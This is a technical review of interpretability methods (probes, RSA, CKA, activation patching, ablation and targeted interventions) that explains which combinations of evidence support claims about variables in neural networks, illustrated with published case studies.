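Suppose we give a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. A positive result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises them to 16 to 4, or 80%. If the second result only repeats the first, the probability stays at 50%, even after ten repetitions.

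Partial dependence also weakens the evidence from a second measurement. Suppose each measurement is positive 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, but half the time the second copies the first. If the first is positive, the second is positive with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 when it is false. The second positive result is then only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which would raise a 50% probability to 60%.

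Which metrics are needed depends on the claim. If a model is known to be either network A or network B, any given probe, RSA or CKA score at the shared site is equally likely for both. A 20% chance that the model uses the site would therefore stay at 20%, however many of these scores we collected.

### Six pairings

For each pair of measurements, the table lists what positive results on both support. A positive CKA result is a high score between two sites, though a low score can also be informative when CKA is paired with patching.

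| Pairing | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and RSA | The variable is decodable and may account for part of the overall arrangement | Whether the model uses it, and whether a confound explains both results |
| RSA and CKA | The variable fits the arrangement at one site, and another site has a similar arrangement | Whether the second site contains the variable |
| CKA and patching | The site affects the answer, and its arrangement either changes or stays similar | Which variable changed, and whether that change affects the answer |
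| RSA and patching | The variable fits the arrangement at a site that affects the answer | Whether the answer depends on that variable or on something else at the site |
| Probe and whole-activation patching | The variable is decodable at a site that affects the answer | Whether the model uses the probed variable there |
| Probe and an intervention that isolates the variable | The answer depends on the variable in the directions changed | Where the variable came from, and what later components do with it |

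RSA can add information after a probe succeeds, because a decodable variable may have little influence on the distances between activations. A probe adds less after a successful RSA. If a variable has two values and every same-value pair of prompts is closer together than every different-value pair, some linear probe must separate the two groups perfectly on those prompts. If no linear boundary separated them, a weighted average of one group's activations would equal a weighted average of the other's. With the same weights, the average squared distance between groups would then equal the mean of the two within-group averages, so the different-value pairs could not all be farther apart.

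RSA and CKA are a weak combination because a site can have a respectable RSA score against the task target and a high CKA with a second site that lacks the task variable. Suppose the first site scores r against the task target, using Williams's centred version of RSA, and the task variable is uncorrelated with everything else there. If the second site is the same except that the task variable is missing, the CKA between them is √(1 − r²), which is 0.92 when r = 0.4. Calculating RSA at both sites avoids this problem.

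The usual, uncentred version of RSA can also make unrelated arrangements look similar. In an example from Williams, two sets of three points in a plane have a CKA of 0, but the cosine similarity between their uncentred RDMs is about 1/3.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of similarity measure matters little when networks solve sufficiently hard tasks. They prove that if two such networks match up to a linear map at two neighbouring layers, the individual units that the task needs must match too. But their strongest conclusions are about minimal networks, which have only the units the task requires. These conclusions don't extend to a residual stream that still contains information the model has finished using.

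When CKA and patching seem to disagree, their results are often compatible, because a layer that adds only the repeated name can change the answer while barely affecting CKA. Apparent agreement can be misleading if a layer adds a large signal about the place and a small one about the name. The place signal lowers CKA, while the name signal changes the answer, so a researcher could easily conclude by mistake that patching had confirmed the importance of the change that CKA detected.

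RSA and patching have a similar weakness, which a researcher can reduce by patching between many pairs of prompts and comparing the effects with the distances between the prompts' activations. In the four-prompt example, patching prompt 3 into prompt 1 moves the activation by 20 units but shouldn't change the answer, because both prompts repeat John. Patching prompt 2 into prompt 1 moves it by only 2 units but should change the answer if the model uses the name. If the effects depend on the name while the distances depend mainly on the place, the overall arrangement of the activations is a poor guide to what the model uses.

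### A decodable variable at a site that matters

Probes and whole-activation patching are often combined, and their errors have different causes. The probe shows that the variable can be decoded at a site, and patching shows that something at that site affects the answer. To conclude that the model uses the variable, we must also assume that the probed variable is the part of the activation responsible for the effect.

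In the IOI task, a probe and a patch can both succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Suppose a site holds two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where that name first appeared. The base and donor prompts both begin "When Mary and John", but the base repeats John and the donor repeats Mary. A probe can read the repeated name from the site, and patching the site changes the answer from Mary to John. But the patch also changes the position from second to first, so a model that uses only the position would give the same result.

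A donor prompt that begins "When John and Mary" and repeats Mary would separate the two explanations. The repeated name changes, but it still first appears as the second name in the prompt. After the patch, a model that uses the name signal should avoid Mary and answer John, while one that uses the position should still avoid the second name in the base prompt and answer Mary. Wang and colleagues found that position has the greater effect in the real circuit, so anyone relying on the original probe and patch would have attributed most of the effect to the wrong variable.

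Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether attention heads that pass several standard tests also carry a computation that can be moved to another prompt. On problems that involved adding or subtracting times, zeroing the outputs of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of problems. Probes could decode task information from the heads, and restoring the leading head's activations at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

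Quirke then patched this head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. The increase was larger, 1.338, when the donor prompt required the same operation as the target, so the patch was moving something more general than the operation. The head is also in the first layer, where it can use only information about individual tokens and their positions, so it would have been surprising if the head had computed which operation to perform.

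In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed the repair test at the prompt tokens, but none transferred the computation cleanly. This result is weaker evidence that the heads lack information about the operation, because wording elsewhere in the prompt may have overridden a real signal. In a check of the method, adding a known task vector raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite.

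### Changing only the probed variable

An intervention that isolates the variable tests the missing assumption directly, and the best version predicts a specific new answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that one site holds the sum of the first two. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the donor input is (4, 5, 6), replacing the site's activation in the base run with the donor's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The result would be 6 if the replacement had no effect, 15 if it copied the donor's answer, and 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the site held only the first number.

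Removal predicts only a drop in performance, and it can't always show which variable caused the drop. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, a 2024 paper, calls this the Rashomon effect. If removing property A has the same impact as removing property B, the test can't show which one explains the behaviour. With swaps, a researcher can look for prompts on which A and B predict different answers, like the IOI prompts that separate name from position.

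Removing the direction a probe finds may not remove the variable. Jiang tested this on sequence models that had to track a running state, such as the depth of nested brackets. After deleting the probe's direction, he trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's, on a scale where chance was 0. The variable was still available in other directions, so a small drop in task performance wasn't evidence that the model didn't need it.

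Jiang argues that a large drop is equally uninformative about whether the model needs the variable, which is true if "needs" means that no other copy could replace the deleted one. A large drop still shows that the model uses the deleted copy, provided the deleted direction carries only the variable. In the (y, y) example, deleting the coordinate that network A reads would make A fail, even though a new probe could recover y from the other coordinate.

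To remove the variable more completely, Jiang repeatedly trained probes and deleted their directions, aiming to continue until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy as a result, but less than 3% when random subspaces of the same dimension were deleted instead. However, the probed state was also the answer the models had to give, so erasing it would be expected to reduce accuracy. A random subspace can also contain much less of the activation's variance than one found by probes, so a stricter control would match the variance as well as the dimension.

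The intervention must also be too simple to construct the variable. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* cites experiments in which unrestricted nonlinear alignments scored almost perfectly on networks with random weights. Restricting the intervention to a few linear directions makes accidental success less likely, although dormant pathways remain a risk.

### Ablate the circuit and probe again

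None of the six pairings tests whether a circuit creates a variable, because they don't compare the variable's decodability with and without the circuit. A researcher can add that comparison as follows:

1. Train probes before and after the circuit, at every token position from which it could get the variable.
2. Ablate the circuit and run the model on the same prompts.
3. Test the original downstream probe on the new activations, then train a new probe there.
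4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random sets of components outside the circuit, equal in number and type and drawn from the same layers.

Suppose a probe scores 52% at the final token before the circuit and 95% after it. When the circuit is ablated, a new downstream probe scores 58%. When each of 99 random sets of components is ablated instead, new probes average 93% and never score below 85%. Ablating the circuit removes 37 of the 43 points gained, while ablating a random set removes 2 on average. No random ablation lowers accuracy as much as ablating the circuit does, so the p-value is 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01.

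If the original probe fails but the new one succeeds, the ablation changed how the site represents the variable, but the variable can still be decoded. If both succeed, either the circuit didn't create the variable or other components compensated, as backup heads do. Ablating the suspected backups together with the circuit would help distinguish these explanations. If the variable was already decodable at an earlier token before the circuit acts, a positive result shows that the circuit moves the variable, not that it computes it.

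The random sets are necessary because removing any part of a model can do some damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ablating the five heads most important for a set of mathematics problems lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by about 41%. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6% on average, with a standard deviation almost as large. Without the random sets, a researcher might mistake a 6% loss for evidence about a particular circuit.

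In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) ran a similar test with distances instead of probes. They measured the distance between a model's representations of "lamb" in phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and how well such distances predict people's judgments of whether the meanings are related. They then disabled the attention patterns of heads that seemed to connect ambiguous words to their context, and compared the effect with that of disabling the patterns of other heads in the same layers.

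In Pythia-14M, the distances at the best layer explained about 15% of the variance in people's judgments. Disabling the candidate heads lowered this by about 3 percentage points more than disabling the control heads did, averaged over training. The comparison used only two control heads, so it gives a limited idea of what disabling an arbitrary head would do. In the larger Pythia-410M, the extra drop averaged only 0.1 percentage points across layers, and by the final layers the effects of disabling candidate and control heads were indistinguishable. Other heads may have supplied the same information by then, which is why the choice of downstream site matters.

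Researchers can also start with the variable and search for the components that compute it. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) learned which weights to keep in a layer so that its output would cluster by a proposed variable. They tested the method on a small transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks. Both required the remainder of a number a, but one also required the remainder of b, and the other the remainder of c.

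Linear probes and the new method found the two variables that each task needed. Nonlinear probes also found the variable that the task didn't need, which suggests that a flexible probe in the creation test might detect information that the circuit did not help make accessible. Ablating the weights for a's remainder ruined both tasks. Ablating the weights for b's or c's remainder ruined the task that needed that variable, but the model kept some performance on the other task. Lepori and colleagues measured the effect on the answers, so the ablations are better evidence that the model relies on these weights than that the weights create the variable for later layers.

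Ablation can provide evidence about where a representation comes from if the researcher measures both the change in the answer and what remains decodable downstream. Mechanistic Validity says that ablation cannot in principle support a claim about what a component represents, which is right if the researcher measures only the change in the answer.

### Which evidence fits which claim

The pairings and the ablation test bear on the three claims about a circuit as follows.

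| Claim | Suitable evidence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit creates the variable | Probes before and after the circuit, repeated after ablation | The variable was just as decodable before the circuit, at the same position |
| The circuit organises its activations by the variable | Probe and RSA on the circuit's outputs, with nuisance variables controlled | The distances no longer follow the variable once nuisance variables are controlled |
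| The model relies on the variable in the circuit | Probe and an intervention that isolates the variable | Swapping the variable has no effect, although a swap along another direction at the same site changes the answer as predicted |

CKA can add to a claim about organisation by showing whether the arrangement of representations changes between layers, but it can't identify the variable responsible. Patching combined with CKA, RSA or an ordinary probe gives preliminary evidence that the model relies on the task information, and it identifies a site worth testing further. The choice of donor prompts can rule out some alternative explanations before the researcher tries to isolate a direction.

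A failed swap along the probe's direction is stronger evidence against that direction than against the claim that the model uses the variable. If a swap along another direction succeeds, the model does use the variable, but the probe found an unused copy of it.

### From mattering to having a role

A researcher can establish that a model relies on a variable at a site and still not know what the components there do with it. Hu and colleagues propose principles for closing such gaps. They begin by requiring researchers to consider how each conclusion depends on the method of measurement. Their five numbered principles are then:

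1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a head or a whole circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that a model represents from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Distinguish the roles of individual components from the way those components depend on each other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and implementations, then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

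The pairings mainly address the second principle. For the third, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component performs and predicting which later quantities should change after an intervention on it. Suppose ablating an S-Inhibition Head in the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference. If the head works by reducing the Name Mover Heads' attention to the repeated name, that attention should rise after the ablation. If the head instead writes directly to the output, that attention should stay the same.

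Mechanistic Validity calls inferring "this head is a name mover" from "this head is in the circuit" the field's most common silent overclaim. For example, ablating one of Quirke's heads, head 12 in layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B, damaged arithmetic, but that alone doesn't show that the head calculates. Restoring its activations at the prompt tokens repaired only 2% of the damage. The head mattered mainly while the model was producing the answer, and further tests showed that the damage to exact answers wasn't specific to arithmetic.

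For the fourth principle, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. This suggests that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone could not have established this. In the IOI circuit, the equivalent experiment would be to ablate the Name Mover Heads alone, the backup heads alone, and both groups together.

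## Studies that combined the metrics

Researchers can compare these methods most clearly in small transformers trained on a single task, because they can write down the possible algorithms before looking inside the model. Most studies of this kind combine linear probes with patching or ablation.

### Agreement in models that track shuffled objects

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used probes and patching to work out which of several algorithms a model had learned. They trained language models, mainly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After each shuffle, the model had to give the current order of the objects. For example, if the objects start as ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA.

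Any shuffle can be done as a series of two-item swaps, and its parity is even or odd depending on whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The parity of the current order is easy to compute because it depends only on how many odd shuffles have occurred, not on when they occurred. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders.

Li and colleagues considered four algorithms and predicted what each method should find if a model used one of them. For patching, they paired sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. They ran the model on the altered sequence, restored the original activations at the first few positions after one layer, and checked whether the final answer recovered. The number of positions they had to restore shows how far the effect of the first shuffle has moved towards the end of the sequence. The table applies their predictions to eight shuffles. A step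 is one round of the algorithm.

| Algorithm | How it works | Orders a probe can read after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps | Positions to restore after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one more shuffle at each step | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Parallel | Finds every order in a fixed number of steps, however long the sequence | 1 until it finishes, then 8 | 1 until it finishes, then 8 |
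| Associative | Combines neighbouring shuffles into twos, then fours, then eights | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Parity-associative | Finds all the parities in parallel and everything else associatively | 1, 2, 4, 8, but all 8 parities early on | 1, 2, 4, 8 if the two final orders have the same parity; otherwise all 8 once the model has found the parities |

Pythia-160M was unlikely to use the sequential algorithm, because it would need about 100 layers to track 100 shuffles that way but has only 12. The associative algorithm needs seven steps for the same 100 shuffles, since each step doubles the number of shuffles combined.

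Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or fully parallel algorithms. Some models matched the predictions for the associative algorithm and others matched those for the parity-associative algorithm, even when their training differed only in the order of the data. The two methods always classified each model the same way.

This agreement is informative because each method covers a weakness of the other. In the second group, a probe could decode the parity from early layers, but the parity might have been a by-product that the model never used. Patching made this unlikely, because when the two final orders had different parities and only some of the positions were restored after the early layers, the model still gave answers with the wrong parity. The final position evidently already encoded a parity, and the model relied on it.

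In the first group, probes found the parity only in the last layer or not at all. That alone would be weak evidence that these models don't compute the parity separately, but patching supports the same conclusion, because it gave the same pattern whether or not the two final orders had the same parity.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. In one parity-associative model, two early attention heads attended significantly more to odd shuffles than to even ones at 90% and 86% of the sequence lengths tested. In an associative model, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths. Parity-associative models also still got the parity right on sequences too long for them to get the exact order right, while associative models began to get both wrong at the same length.

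Li and colleagues stress that these patterns are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, so a model could show them while using another method. Changing the parity alone would be a more direct test. In parity-associative models trained on three objects, the activations for the six orders formed a triangular prism, with the three even orders at one end and the three odd orders at the other. If the model uses the axis between the ends, moving an activation along it to the other end should change the answer to the order at the matching corner. Different models paired the orders differently, so a researcher would have to work out the expected answer for each model.

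### Quotients that the output doesn't read

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) studied a task for which the formula is known, and found that the probes suggested the wrong account of how information reaches the output. They trained three 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit's position D counts from 0 at the right, and the answer is

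⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod gives the remainder after division. For N = 255, B = 10 and D = 1, the steps are B^D = 10, N/B^D = 25.5, rounding down to 25, and a remainder of 5, which is the tens digit of 255. N ranged from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. On combinations of N and B that they had held out from training, the models were right 99.83% of the time on average.

The prompt gives N, then B, then D, so the D token can collect information about all three. Darade and Thorat fitted linear probes to the residual stream at every token. At the D token, the R² was 1.00 for B^D at layer 0 and 0.96 for both the exact and the rounded quotient at layer 2. The probes decoded the final answer best at an output position in layer 9, with an R² of 0.94. These results follow the order of the steps in the formula, which makes it look as if the model carries them out one by one.

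As a control for these scores, a linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.50 for the quotients, so the network had made them much more accessible than they were in the input. But a second control showed that the quotients were already highly decodable in networks with random weights. Training closed at most 33% of the gap between the random-network score and a perfect score for the quotients at the D token, compared with 98% for B^D.

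The quotient is also easier to predict than it seems. It equals N when D is 0 and is usually far smaller otherwise, so most of its variance comes from problems where D is 0. A rule that predicts N when D is 0 and 22 otherwise has an R² of 0.97 over all the problems in the task's range, although it ignores the base and does no division. The figure for a held-out set would depend on which bases it contained. An R² of 0.96 is therefore weak evidence that the D token represents the quotient. Scoring the probe only on problems where D is at least 1 would be a stricter test.

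Darade and Thorat next tested what the output positions read from the D token, first by blocking their attention to it in selected layers. Blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking layers 2 to 9 left it at 91.04%, but blocking layers 1 to 9 reduced it to 35.06%. The important read was therefore in layer 1, which takes as input the D token's representation after layer 0. Later reads could partly replace it, since accuracy was still 73.08% when only layers 0 and 1 were blocked. The timing alone is not enough to determine what the output positions read, because the quotients were already highly decodable at the earliest layers.

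Darade and Thorat then used a form of path patching. An attention head compares its query vector with each token's key vector to determine how much to attend to that token, and it copies information from the token's value vector. They replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the D token, in every layer, with those from a donor prompt. They left the D token's residual stream and all other connections unchanged.

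| What differs in the donor prompt | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the original problem is 255 in base 10 with D = 1, and the donor has N = 275. The donor's quotient is 27.5, so if the output positions relied on a quotient from the D token, the answer should change from 5 to 7, but it stayed at 5. Changing the donor's D to 0 would make the answer the ones digit, which is also 5 here, so the researchers used only donors with a different answer.

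Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task and blocked the rest. In the resulting circuit, the D token receives information only from the tag that introduces it, so it can't hold anything about N or B. The models still answered 93.40% of held-out problems correctly, using about 20% of the candidate connections. The earlier patching result is therefore unlikely to be explained by the original value of N reaching the output from N's own tokens and outweighing the patched value, much as unpatched demonstrations preserved the original task in Cheng and Zhang's experiments on in-context learning. Information about N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes, and 17 of the 18 routes found in any of the three models appeared in all of them.

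Darade and Thorat conclude only that the quotients are not the main information that the output positions get from the D token, which is a narrower claim than their title makes. They didn't work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, so the model might still carry out the formula there. They also suggest that a quotient could appear at a token where the model doesn't use it because a transformer applies the same MLP weights at every position. Weights that help compute the answer at the output may produce similar quantities elsewhere.

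### Removing directions and masking attention

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared the effect of removing a connection with the effect of removing directions from the residual stream, whereas path patching tested what passes along a connection. Their transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and learned to continue sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, which the researchers call the top of the stack.

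They examined two other variables that describe the nesting. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, which is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 after each token of the example in turn. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that represents the nesting. They measured performance by long-distance accuracy, which counts only closing brackets at least 10 positions from their opening brackets. It was at least 98.2% in the original models and above 99.8% in four harder versions with more bracket types or deeper nesting.

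Probes predicted depth moderately well, with an R² of 0.44 in one of the original models and between 0.71 and 0.89 in the harder versions. They predicted distance much less well, with a correlation of 0.35 between predicted and true distances and an R² of −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the average.

Removing the depth directions had no effect on long-distance accuracy in the harder versions. The table shows the results for distance and for attention.

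| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Same intervention on random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| Remove 16 distance directions | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| Mask attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 | −0.014 |

The masking result is strong evidence that the models rely on looking up the matching bracket. The second-layer attention head gave that bracket more than 98% of its attention in each of the harder versions, and the models nearly always failed with that one connection masked.

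The evidence that the models don't use depth or distance is weaker. Sharma and colleagues also removed the directions that encode the type of the matching bracket, which a probe decoded from the residual stream with perfect accuracy. This had a much smaller effect than masking attention, even though the model needs the type to close the bracket. So a small effect from removing the directions for depth or distance doesn't show that the models don't use them. The models may have had copies of the information in other directions, as Jiang's sequence models did.

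Another problem is that Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the output of the last layer, after both attention heads had run. Removing a direction there can't affect the heads' attention patterns, only how the model turns the final activation into a prediction.

Long-distance accuracy is also a poor test of whether a model uses depth. It measures whether the model closes the right bracket, which doesn't require counting how many are open. Depth matters for avoiding two other errors, opening another bracket at the maximum depth and ending the sequence while any bracket is still open. Measuring those errors after removing the depth directions would be more informative.

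In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues also tested the probes' directions where the model computes attention, by removing the corresponding components from the second layer's queries and keys. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions, 0.82 for 16 and 0.89 for 32. Keeping only these components was also harmful. They conclude that attention probably uses the decodable geometry to find the matching bracket. If so, the directions are part of the mechanism, even though removing them from the residual stream appeared harmless. But they don't report the effect of removing random components of the same size from the queries and keys. In the residual stream, removing random directions did more damage than removing the probes' directions, so this comparison is needed before attributing the effect to the probed variables.

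They also patched activations at the closing bracket. Restoring the activation just before the second layer's attention recovered none of the right answers, and restoring it just afterwards recovered all of them. The second result was inevitable, as they note, because all the information that determines this prediction passes through that activation. The first is more informative because it shows that the information needed to correct the answer had not yet reached the closing bracket.

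The same architecture showed a similar pattern when trained on sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. Masking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth did part of this lookup in the first layer, and failed only when both layers were masked. One of the bracket models also learned to do its lookup in the first layer, so a mask that has no effect in one trained model may remove an essential connection in another.

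*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes could decode many task variables in networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but that removing the directions the probes found often did no more harm than removing random ones. As in the bracket study, it matters where and how the researchers removed the directions, and whether the information survived elsewhere.

### Influential activations that probes read poorly

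*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports the opposite mismatch in a vision transformer. Object tokens in the middle layers affected the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. The images showed black squares and rectangles on a grid. The network divides an image into patches and processes each patch as a token. Each square filled exactly one patch, which made it possible to change the activation for a single object.

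In one comparison, the first image contained a square and the second contained the same square and a rectangle. In early layers, copying the rectangle's activation into the first image changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. Surprisingly, copying the square's activation from the second image into the first had the same effect in the middle layers, even though the square's image patch was identical in both inputs. The square's token therefore contained some information about the rest of the image by that point.

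The researchers suggest that attention may read partial information about the count from many object tokens at this stage. Further experiments support the idea that a single token carries only part of this information. When the clean image had three objects and the altered image kept only the rectangle, copying the rectangle's activation raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. With four objects, copying the activations of the rectangle and one square raised the answer to 3 at some layers, but copying those of the rectangle and any two squares never raised it to 4.

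The probes and patches also tested different things. Each probe had to choose among ten possible counts using one token, while the simplest patching experiment only had to switch the answer between 1 and 2. A signal that roughly means "there is another object" could be enough for the patch but not for the probe. Training a probe to distinguish the same pairs of counts using several object tokens at once would be a fairer comparison.

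A few studies of language models found similar results. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a study by Nadaf in which adding function vectors steered the answer in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model even though three different decoders had failed to read the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patched hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into runs where it had to answer directly, and trained probes to predict which states would recover the right answer. The probe for Qwen 2.5 7B on a test of causal judgement was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52, but directions built from the same states raised accuracy on the test to 86%. That probe was the weakest of the model's 25, which had an average AUROC of 0.80, so such cases seem to be exceptions.

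### Readability and steering during training

A mismatch in a fully trained model doesn't show how it arose. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed probes and interventions through training in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The study used eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000, and four families of tasks that required the model to choose a designated answer. At each checkpoint, Xun measured three things:

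1. How well a linear probe could read the target variable from the residual stream.
2. How well the model's own answer score, the logit of the designated answer minus the highest other logit, predicted the variable.
3. How much the answer score changed after adding the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation.

The probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 by step 1,000 in every model. The model's own answer score improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the answer score's AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding random directions of the same length. The gap between reading the information with the probe and steering the model with its direction didn't clearly shrink or grow with model size.

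Four of the other five combinations lowered the answer score, all within the first 2,000 steps, and the fifth raised it. Xun counted an effect as significant if it was at least two standard deviations from the average for random directions. About two of 48 results would pass by chance, so these five are weak evidence of real effects.

The 43 null results also call for caution. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so an edit of length 1 was about 26 times this size at first and less than half of it at the end. Xun tried several strengths and found no trend, which makes it less likely that the edits were too small. But in the two largest models, random directions typically changed the answer score by 0.029 and 0.033, while the probe's direction never changed it by more than 0.016 in any model.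 The experiment could easily have missed small effects in these two models.

Xun interprets the results to mean that models encode the variable more and more strongly in their activations while later components use it less and less. Xun's evidence is that the effect of the edit was below 0.11% of the activation's size along the direction at the end of training in the three largest models. However, this ratio divides a change in logits by the size of an activation, so it doesn't measure the share of a signal that reaches the output. It also falls whenever the activation grows and the effect of the fixed edit stays the same.

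The probes may have succeeded very early because the wording of the prompt gives away the target variable. If so, a probe might do almost as well on an untrained model, as Darade and Thorat found with their quotients. Running the same probes on the untrained Pythia models would test this. The early failure of steering is unsurprising, because the largest model's answer score was then little better than chance. The late checkpoints are more interesting, because the model had learned the task but the probe's direction still had no detectable effect.

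Other experiments on Pythia models show that probe directions can affect behaviour. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of grammatical tasks, swaps the component along a direction between matched sentences, so the activations themselves determine the size of the change. In one of the larger Pythia models, a probe's direction scored 5.69 on subject–verb agreement across an intervening phrase, compared with 6.21 for a DAS direction and 0.00 for a random one. The gap between the probe and DAS was much wider for some other constructions, such as sentences that mislead the reader about their structure, where the probe scored 3.99 and DAS 11.90. Xun's null results may therefore reflect the particular tasks, the directions that the probes found, or the fixed edits, and they don't imply that probe directions in these models are generally unused.

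The relation between decoding and control also varies across models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested directions meant to represent relations between broad and narrow concepts. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the relations were fairly easy to decode and the directions had a fairly strong effect on the model's predictions. In Qwen3 14B, the relations were often about as easy to decode, but the directions had little effect. Qwen3 14B is both larger than the Llama models and from a different family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

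*When Decodability Is Not Enough* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026) applies causal tests to representations of logical validity, meaning whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Klein lists it among the studies that ask whether a decodable direction drives behaviour. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) found that language models represent validity linearly and that steering can change their judgements of it. Plausibility is an important confound because valid arguments in ordinary text often have plausible conclusions. Testing whether a model uses validity would therefore require both valid and invalid arguments, each with plausible and implausible conclusions.

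### What to test when the metrics disagree

A probe can also recover the right answer on prompts that the model gets wrong, even when the model has not lost that information on the way to its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1, and the model's logits for answers 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2, respectively. The second logit is always negative, so the model always answers 0. But that logit is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the right answer can still be decoded from the logits. To find out whether the information was lost, a researcher should compare the probe with a decoder trained on the logits, using the same prompts for both.

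In many apparent conflicts, the two methods test different variables, sites or contrasts. Each experiment in the table is meant to distinguish between the explanations beside it. Some rows also cover RSA and CKA, which can disagree with patching for the reasons given earlier.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds, but patching the whole activation has no effect | The information is left over from earlier layers, or other positions hold copies | Patch all the positions that hold the variable together, then repeat at earlier layers |
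| Patching the whole activation works, but a swap along the probe's direction doesn't | The model uses another direction, or something else at the site changes the answer | Train DAS at the same site and test it on new prompts with varied donors |
| A probe succeeds, but adding its direction has no effect | The edit has the wrong size, the direction is unused, or the task doesn't depend on the variable | Check that the answer changes with the variable, then swap the component between matched prompts |
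| A probe fails, but patching works | The variable is nonlinear or spread over several positions, the probe has too little data, or the patch carries something else | Probe the exact contrast used for patching, with more data and several positions at once; then patch from donors that share the variable's value |
| A token encodes a variable, but patching what later positions read from it has no effect | Later positions don't read the variable there, or the original value reaches them by another route | Block the connections that bring the variable to the token and measure performance |
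| Removing a direction does little, but masking attention does a lot | The direction helps only to choose where to attend, other directions hold copies, or the removal came too late | Remove the direction before the attention step, compare with random directions of equal variance, and train a new probe |
| A probe does equally well before and after training | The wording of the input or the untrained network makes the variable decodable | Score the probe on prompts where simple rules fail, and compare it again with untrained networks |
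| Two probes are equally accurate, but swaps along their directions have different effects | One probe partly measures a nuisance variable, or reads an unused copy | Test both on prompts where the task and nuisance variables disagree, then repeat the swaps with the nuisance variable fixed |
| RSA gives a high score, but patching has little effect | The site organises the variable without using it, backup components compensate, or a confound produces the geometry | Break the confound with new prompts, then patch the site together with likely backups |
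| CKA stays high, but patching changes the answer | The variable accounts for little of the variance | Subtract the averages for each nuisance value, recompute CKA, and probe both sets of activations |
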